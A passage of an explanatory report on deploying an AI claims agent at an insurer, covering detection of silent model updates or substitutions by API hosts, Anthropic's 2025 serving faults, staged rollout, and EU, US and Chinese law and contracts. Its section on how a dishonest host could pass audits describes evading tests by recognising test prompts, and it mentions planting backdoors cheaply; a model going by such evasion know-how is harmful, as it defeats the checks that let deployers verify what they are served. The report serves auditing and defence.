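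In a real suspension, the engineers should record when they switched, which claims the fallback handled and which settings it used. When the main model comes back, they should treat it as a new version and rerun the tests before switching back. In July 2026, that would have meant testing Fable 5 with its new filter while the fallback continued to draft payments.

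## Detecting updates, substitutions and decline after launch

An agent that passed every test in November can perform worse by March, even if the insurer has changed nothing. In options A and C, another company controls the weights, their precision, the serving software, the filters and the routing of each request to a server or model. It may also add its own instructions (a system prompt). In option B, all of these stay the same until the engineers change them, but performance can still decline as customers send new kinds of claims and attackers find new tricks.

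### What a pinned version covers

Many APIs offer both a general model name, which moves to each new release, and a pinned name, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which should stay with one version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have no practical way to verify that the model behind a pinned name stays the same. The insurer should still use a pinned name, because a general one lets the developer swap the model overnight. But the pin may cover only the weights, so the insurer should ask whether the hardware, serving software and filters can change.

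The software around a model can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's usual tests had shown no problem with that instruction, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected, but the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. An insurer that had built an agent with the kit could have seen it get worse while running on the same model. Its engineers should pin the kit's version as well as the model's, and set the reasoning effort themselves.

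A host can also send requests for one model to another. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size. It announced the change in its public changelog, but customers who didn't read that could easily have missed the switch.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed measurably in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour over several months, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). They compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so the study doesn't show that a pinned version changed.

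In option B, the engineers can rule out a change in the weights by rechecking the hashes, but they have to install the developer's corrections themselves.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that serve Claude made some of its answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first began on 5 August, when some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a forthcoming feature that would allow prompts of up to a million tokens. About 0.8% of requests were affected at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a user had reached the wrong server, their follow-up messages were likely to go there too. On Amazon Bedrock the share peaked at only 0.18%, so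 customers of the same model could have had very different experiences.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third problem came from a repair. Claude's software sometimes dropped the most probable next token because two parts of the calculation used different precision. A workaround from December 2024 had dealt with one case of this. In late August Anthropic rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet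 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The symptoms also varied between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

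The insurer would have had little chance of noticing the first fault in its early weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent normally got 88% of claims right but only 44% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of claims misrouted, its overall accuracy would have fallen by about 0.35 percentage points. In the worst hour, it would have fallen by 7 points.

### How many claims reveal a decline

If accuracy falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and the engineers compare two runs on different claims, the number of claims they need in each run is

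*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a real fall, at 80%. Detecting a fall from 88% to 84% with that power requires about 1,180 claims in each run. With 400 in each, the engineers would detect it only 37% of the time.

Using the same claims in both runs helps, as it did when the insurer compared two models. If an update turns 6% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 385 claims are enough to detect the four-point fall. The insurer's 400 test claims are therefore just enough, as long as the update leaves most answers unchanged.

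Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If a host answers a tenth of requests with a model that is 10 points worse, accuracy falls by 1 point, and detecting that takes about 17,000 claims in each of two independent runs. The insurer takes almost six months to receive that many claims, and its handlers would have to work out the right answer to every one. Detecting the 0.35-point fall would take about 135,000 claims per run.

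Frequent testing produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5% significance level gives about 18 a year even if nothing changes. The engineers could repeat the test on new claims after each alarm, which would reduce this to about one a year. But if each test has 80% power, both would detect a real change only 64% of the time.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* instead accumulates evidence in e-values. An e-value works like the balance of someone who starts with £1 and bets at fair odds that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, however often the engineers check it.

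The handlers' corrections are easier to collect as evidence. The handlers check about 100 drafts a day, or roughly 1,200 in 12 days. A rise in corrections could come from a worse model or from harder claims. To tell these apart, the engineers can test each update on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh one, as *RADE* (2026) recommends. If the agent does worse only on the fresh set, the claims have probably changed. If it does worse on both sets, the cause is more likely to be in the system. A fall in corrections doesn't always mean the drafts are better, since handlers may have stopped reading them.

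### Testing whether the model itself has changed

Statistical tests can detect a different model with far fewer requests than accuracy checks alone, because they examine which tokens the model chooses, either instead of or in addition to whether its answers are right. Different tests need different kinds of access.

| Test | Does the auditor need the weights? | What the endpoint must provide |
|---|---|---|
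| Two-sample test | No, to compare an endpoint with its own past; otherwise a trusted copy of the model | Text |
| Border inputs | No | Text, at the lowest temperature |
| Log-probability tracking | No | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Yes | Text, with known sampling settings |
| Token-DiFR | Yes | Text, with a shared random seed or at temperature zero |
| API-TAIL | Yes | Text |

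In option A the insurer can use only the first three, which can show that the model has changed but not that it was the advertised one to begin with. In option C the insurer can use all six, if the host provides what those six require.

**Two-sample tests** compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, such as last month's and today's. The auditor measures how much more alike the answers are within each set than between the sets, then randomly shuffles the answers between the sets many times, measuring again each time. If the shuffled sets rarely differ as much as the original ones, the model or its settings have probably changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that one such test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It detected copies of larger models more often, but not when only 20% of the answers came from the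 8-bit copy.

Tests can also flag harmless differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found a host that left out the space at the start of each answer. A two-sample test flagged the host every time, but only 21% of the time once the researchers restored the space.

Zhu and colleagues' **rank-based uniformity test** sends the host 100 ordinary prompts and generates 100 answers to each on a local copy of the model the host claims to run. It scores every answer by how far down the local copy's list of likely tokens the answer's tokens appear. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local answers. The test's power, or chance of detecting a substitution, was 39–64% for 4-bit copies of three models but only 5–13% for 8-bit copies, averaged over every share of substituted answers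 from none to all.

**Log-probability tracking** can detect changes to a model if the API returns the probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. The auditor repeatedly sends a single letter, asks for one token in reply and averages the results to smooth out small fluctuations. Chauvin and colleagues found that even one step of fine-tuning shifted the averages detectably. Given a changed and an unchanged model, the test gave the changed one the higher score about 91% of the time. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter returned the probabilities.

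Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, most of them for months, and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers couldn't confirm the causes. When they asked about some of the changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

**Border inputs** are prompts for which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied, so a tiny change in the weights can determine which one the model produces. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) find such prompts by trial and error, then send five of them three times each. If the ties are exact, a single prompt gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five prompts do so in only about one check in a thousand. Over 23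 days, the researchers detected lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints, one of which Together AI's changelog confirmed. This method would probably suit option A best if the developer hides the probabilities but allows a low temperature.

**Token-DiFR** replays the host's answer on a trusted copy of the model. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, but a copy that uses the same random seed should make almost the same choices. For each token that differs, the auditor measures how far it was from being the copy's choice. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched when the host ran the model correctly. The test distinguished 4-bit versions from the correct model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the model's working memory, and it sometimes missed smaller changes, such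 as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

**API-TAIL**, from October 2026, tests whether a host answers only some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer is. Honest hosts choose different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole set. If the host has used a substitute model, some answers will still be very surprising after this adjustment. The endpoint fails the test if there are more of these than honest settings normally produce.

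*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 apparently honest endpoints and got false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one set-up with short answers, the test detected it 9% of the time when it answered 5% of requests, 33% of the time when it answered 10%, and 73% of the time when it answered 25%. In another set-up, with longer answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%.

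Even so, 200 requests are far fewer than the 17,000 claims an accuracy test would need, and the API charges were less than 16 cents. Mei and colleagues also gave the rank-based and two-sample tests the same allowance for honest settings, and neither test detected the main substitutes when they answered a tenth of requests. They were comparing their own method with its rivals, but they adapted the older tests to the same data.

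An alarm from any of these tests is a reason to ask the host what changed, not proof of fraud. For example, in 79–99% of audits, API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. Before running a test, the insurer should work out whether the test could detect substitution in the share of requests that matters. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for estimating in advance how many requests a test needs.

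### How a dishonest host could pass

These tests work only if the host treats test requests like any others. Cai and colleagues warn that a host could recognise known test prompts and answer those with the advertised model. It could also mix in so few substitute answers that a test would probably miss them, or stop returning probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues add that a host could choose to behave honestly only at temperature zero, the setting where Token-DiFR is easiest to use.

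The insurer can make its tests harder to recognise by sending its own anonymised claim letters among ordinary requests. Attestation from a trusted execution environment is stronger evidence, if the host offers it. In Cai and colleagues' test, the hardware reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%.

### When to retest

The engineers shouldn't wait for an alarm to run tests if they know something has changed. They can agree in advance which events call for which tests.

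| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or any other change to the weights | All tests |
| New host, hardware, precision or serving software | Conformance check, test claims and a sample of refusal tests |
| New filter | Difficult legitimate letters and known attacks |
| New prompt, agent kit or tool | Test claims and hijacking tests |
| New policy wording or type of claim | New claims with answers agreed by handlers |
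| Newly published attack | Hijacking tests, with the new attack added |
| Unexplained alarm or rise in corrections | Conformance check first, then test claims |

Some checks can run on every draft. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes written rules for what a model may do, such as always producing valid data in a required format. The insurer could include its check that each quoted clause appears in the policy, because this doesn't require knowing the right answer to the claim.

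After an update, the engineers can also measure the share of test claims that get a different outcome, such as "reject" instead of "pay". *RADE* uses this share as a simple measure of drift. Suppose 22 of the 400 outcomes change, while two runs of the old version differ on nine. The update has probably changed the agent's decisions, and a handler can read those 22 claims to see whether the new decisions are better. This measure misses a payment that falls from £900 to £90, because the outcome is still "pay", so the engineers need to compare the amounts too.

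### Rolling out an update and going back

If the old version is still available, the insurer can introduce the new one in stages. At first, the new version drafts payments for live claims without showing them to the handlers. It then takes a random 5% of claims for two weeks. At 100 claims a day, that is about 70 claims, which gives a 97% chance of encountering a fault that affects one claim in 20, but only a 30% chance for one that affects one in 200. Anthropic didn't catch its 2025 faults in its small first groups, so the engineers should keep monitoring after they move to 25% and then to all claims.

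They should decide beforehand what would make them go back. One rule might be any payment that gets past the cap, or 20 or more wrong drafts in a batch of 100. At the agent's usual error rate of 12%, a batch would reach 20 by chance about 1.5% of the time. If the error rate had doubled, it would do so about 85% of the time. (All these figures are illustrative.)

To return to an earlier version, the engineers need to restore the prompts, settings, filters and agent kit as well as the model, so they should save them together. In option B they can go back whenever they like. In options A and C they can go back only while the supplier still offers the old version, and they can't reverse a change the supplier makes behind a pinned name. If they can't go back, they would have to switch to the fallback model or let handlers take over. Afterwards they should use the logs to find the claims that the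 faulty version handled and recheck the rejections first, because a customer whose claim was wrongly rejected may not complain.

### What notice to expect

A developer should announce changes to weights, filters, default settings and system prompts before making them, and keep the old version available long enough for customers to test the new one. If a security fix can't wait, the developer should tell customers when it makes the change. It should put the exact version and date on every published test result. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a developer's documents may describe a different model from the one that customers reach.

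A host should announce changes to a model's revision, precision or serving software. If it withdraws a model, it should return an error instead of redirecting requests, because the insurer's software already alerts an engineer to repeated errors.

Both should also report faults they discover later. Anthropic announced on its status page on 12 September 2025 that it had found the causes of the three faults (*Model output quality*, 2025). It published its full account five days later, six weeks after the first fault began. The account gives dates, models and shares of requests, which is more than many suppliers disclose. But if 0.8% of the insurer's 3,000 claims that month had gone to the wrong servers, the insurer would have had to recheck all 3,000 to find the 24 affected. A supplier that can identify the affected requests should send each customer a list of theirs.

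## Duties and liability under law and contract

Suppliers voluntarily provide some of the notice and information the insurer needs, and the law requires them to provide some of the rest. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. The insurer is British, so we will assume it also has an Irish subsidiary that will use the same claims agent.

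### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act calls a model's developer its "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what every provider of a general-purpose model must do:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
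- appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere

The second duty matters most to the insurer. The developer must supply, without being asked, information that covers the model's intended tasks, how to integrate the model, and where the training data came from.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. They must also run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

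The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to recall a model, but recalling an open-weight model would only stop further downloads from the developer.

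Many developers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that only official standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for models. Still, the insurer can ask whether a developer has signed the Code and which chapters it left out. A company that builds on a model can also complain to the EU's AI Office if the developer breaks the rules.

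### The open-source exemption

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a model with open weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A ban on commercial use or a requirement to get another licence above a certain number of users disqualifies the model. Proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses are acceptable. A developer that publishes weights can also sell optional services, such as a paid API, and keep the exemption, but loses it if customers can reach the model only through its paid platform.

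An exempt developer must still publish the model's capabilities, limitations and integration requirements. But the insurer could have a stronger legal right to information about the closed model in option A than about the open-weight model in B or C.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), fine-tuning an open-weight model makes the insurer the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

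The guidelines estimate training compute for some large language models as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and *D* the number of training tokens. This formula is for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large open-weight models use only some of them, so it makes sense to count only the active ones.

Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12, or 2.9 × 10^24, operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 9.6 × 10^23. Ten years of the insurer's claims, at about 2,800 tokens each, would come to 1 billion tokens (an illustrative figure). Fine-tuning on all of them once would take about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/5,000 of the threshold. The insurer would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

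If the insurer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 operations, still about 170 times what the insurer would use. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case it also takes on the extra duties for such models.

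The test spares ordinary deployers a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Someone can remove a model's refusals or plant a backdoor with a tiny fraction of the model's training compute, while a company that trained a model on 5 trillion tokens of harmless translations would become a provider.

If five companies in turn each modify a model using a tenth of its original training compute, together they add half the original amount, but apparently none of them reaches the one-third threshold. The Commission could still apply its broader rule about significant changes, since the threshold is only indicative. It accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and says it may change its approach. The guidelines aren't binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

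If a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the insurer can become the model's provider without training anything. Under the guidelines, the provider is then the company that builds the model into a system and uses it in the EU. The engineers should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion, especially in option B.

### The insurer's own duties

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which combine a model with other software. The insurer builds the claims agent and puts it into service, so it would probably be the system's provider. It is also the deployer. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that deployers are those who take responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how they use it, even if they have no technical control. The insurer therefore can't avoid being a deployer by choosing a closed model.

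Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. If the agent talks to customers directly, it needs such a notice. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark that text in a way machines can detect. The insurer should check whether this applies to the letters its agent drafts. In option A the developer may already add the marking, but in option B the insurer may have to add it.

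The insurer must also take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, softened this duty.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the claims agent probably isn't one. In insurance, the high-risk category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude home insurance, as well as systems that check whether a claim is valid or work out the payment, even in health insurance. The guidelines are still a draft, but the insurer's position is fairly clear.

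New uses could change that. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* warns that if one purpose of a system is high-risk, the whole system is high-risk. If the Irish subsidiary later used the agent to price health policies, the claims work would come under the stricter rules too.

The deliberately wrong drafts that the insurer uses to test its handlers create a less obvious risk. The draft guidelines treat AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance, including the quality of their work, as potentially high-risk. A manager can count the errors that the whole team catches. But if the agent rates individual handlers, or gives them harder claims based on their record, the insurer may have unintentionally built a high-risk system.

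Under the EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, in many cases, tell the people it affects. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities have stricter rules.

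The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, access and help they will give. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. An open-weight developer would therefore seem to need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on its model, including companies it doesn't know about. It is hard to see how this will work for a model with millions of downloads. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of the duty to have such an agreement punishable by fines.

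For the claims agent, ordinary insurance rules matter more than the AI Act. British rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. If the agent misreads an exclusion and a handler approves the rejection, the customer can complain to the insurer, whichever of the three options the insurer uses and whoever trained the model.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies, through each member state's laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it explicitly treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer whose claim an AI agent wrongly rejects can't use it.

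It could still affect an insurer that puts AI into a product. Suppose the Irish subsidiary gives customers a leak detector under its own brand, with a small open-weight model that decides when to shut off the water. The model misses a burst pipe, and the flood ruins a family's furniture. The subsidiary presents itself as the manufacturer, so the family can claim from it, even though another company made the model and gave it away.

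The family may also be able to claim from the model's developer, depending on how the developer released the model. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university researcher published the model as a hobby, only the subsidiary would be liable. If the developer sold the model as a component, the family could claim from either the developer or the subsidiary.

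It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that publishes free weights partly to attract customers to its paid API. The company charges nothing for the download, which supports applying the exemption, but the release is part of its business, so the courts will have to decide. A licence with heavy restrictions might not count as free and open-source at all.

Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale, if the defect comes from an update under their control or from their failure to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. In option B, the subsidiary would have to replace a faulty model in every detector. If the detector needed a hosted model to work, the directive would treat the hosted service as a component, and the developer or host might share the liability.

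The directive makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The subsidiary would therefore want records of the model version, settings and tests for each detector, and a contractual right to get them from any host. The subsidiary can't use its terms and conditions to exclude liability to the family.

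### The United States and China

American states have regulated the largest developers first. California's frontier-model law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether open or closed. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Training the 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take about one thirty-fifth of the operations in California's threshold.

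Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be held liable as its developer. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session starts in January 2027. Cooley notes that many regulatory frameworks don't yet distinguish open-weight from closed models.

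Financial regulators concentrate on the company that uses the model. In 2023, American state insurance regulators agreed on a bulletin, which many states have since adopted, that holds insurers responsible for decisions they make with another company's AI. Under the bulletin, insurers should investigate their suppliers and, where they can, obtain audit rights and a promise to cooperate with regulators. Under federal guidance, using a supplier likewise doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility. An insurer can negotiate such terms in options A and C, but it has nobody to negotiate with when it downloads a model for free.

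Cooley also advises companies to check whether trade restrictions apply to a foreign developer. The United States put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts American exports to the company but doesn't in itself forbid anyone to use its models.

China regulates public AI services more than the release of model weights. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public, including through an API, is responsible for the content the service generates. A Chinese host would therefore have duties of its own even if it hadn't trained the model. A company that uses a model only internally is generally exempt.

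### What the contracts add

The contract matters more than these laws in most of the insurer's dealings with its suppliers. The table compares Anthropic's commercial terms and policies, as they stood in 2025, with two common open-weight licences: MIT, which GLM-5.2 uses, and Apache 2.0, which OpenAI's gpt-oss uses. Providers of closed services often revise their terms, so the insurer should read the current version.

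| Term | Closed API (Anthropic, 2025) | MIT licence | Apache 2.0 licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty that answers are right | None | None | None |
| Indemnity | Covers intellectual property claims over paid use and outputs, with exceptions | None | None |
| Permitted testing | Attempts to get past safeguards need permission | No limits | No limits |
| Notice of change | 30 days for new terms; normally at least 60 days before a model retires | Not needed, as the copy doesn't change | Not needed, as the copy doesn't change |
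| Limits on use | Usage policy; no training of competing models | Keep the copyright notice | Keep notices and mark changed files; patent rights end for users who sue over patents in the model |

If a publisher sues the insurer because a letter copied its text, the developer of the closed service will normally defend the case. This is a valuable protection that the licences lack. An insurer is unlikely to face such a lawsuit, but an advertising agency is much more likely to.

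None of the three contracts would help much with the insurer's most likely loss, a wrong payment. In the earlier example, an update made the agent pay for slow leaks, which cost the insurer £20,000 a month. The developer never promised that the agent would read policies correctly, so the insurer probably couldn't recover anything.

Even if the developer had broken a promise, the insurer might recover little, because suppliers often cap their liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. In this illustrative example, the insurer pays £10,800 a year in option A, at 30p per claim, so a cap at that amount would cover about 16 days of the loss. In option C it pays £1,440, which would cover about two days. Limiting how much the agent can pay out therefore protects the insurer far better than an indemnity does.

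In C, the insurer also has a contract with the host, and should check whether any indemnity in it covers the model itself or only the servers. The developer's licence binds the host too. GLM-5.3's licence, for example, has a condition for very large companies. This wouldn't affect an insurer with 3,000 claims a month, but it might affect a large cloud company, so the insurer should ask the host to confirm its right to offer the model. If the condition limits use by number of users, or makes large companies pay, it would also disqualify GLM-5.3 from the AI Act's open-source exemption.

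Applied to the claims agent, the rules and contracts come out roughly as follows.

| Question | A: closed model, developer's API | B: open weights, own servers | C: open weights, third-party host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the model's provider under the AI Act? | Developer | Developer, unless the insurer changes the model significantly or the developer has excluded the EU | Developer, with the same exceptions for the insurer or host |
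| What information does the law entitle the insurer to? | The documentation for companies that build on the model | Only published information, if the model is exempt | As in B, plus whatever the host's contract promises |
| Who answers to the customer for a wrong rejection? | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Who defends a copyright claim? | Developer, within the terms | Insurer | Insurer, unless the host offers an indemnity |
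| Who may attack the agent to test it? | Insurer, with the developer's permission | Insurer | Insurer, with the host's permission |

### Developers or deployers?

Lawmakers could put more of these duties on developers. Özcan and colleagues argue that before a developer releases weights, a rigorous assessment should show that it can control the risks, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, so a duty that starts after release comes too late. Licence restrictions are a weak substitute, and Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence forbade it.

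But a developer that gives a model away earns nothing from the download. If it had to pay for every harm, it might stop publishing weights, and companies like the insurer would lose an option that suits them. The developers that kept publishing might be those that European courts can't easily reach. The AI Act makes this problem slightly worse, because exempt developers outside the EU don't need a representative there.

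A deployer, such as an insurer, is easier to hold responsible. A policyholder knows who the insurer is, has a contract with it and can complain to a regulator in the same country. The insurer also chose the model and profits from it.

If only deployers have to pay, however, the developer may have no financial reason to find a fault in the weights, even if 1,000 companies each compensate their own customers for it. Small deployers would also pay for faults they had no realistic way of finding.

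The best arrangement is probably for the customer to claim from the deployer, and for the deployer to recover the money from a commercial developer if the fault existed at release and reasonable testing wouldn't have found it. A hobbyist who publishes a model would owe nothing, and a deployer that skipped its tests would bear the loss itself. The Product Liability Directive comes close to this arrangement for floods and injuries. For a wrongly rejected insurance claim, how much the deployer can recover depends on its contract, and standard terms allow almost nothing.
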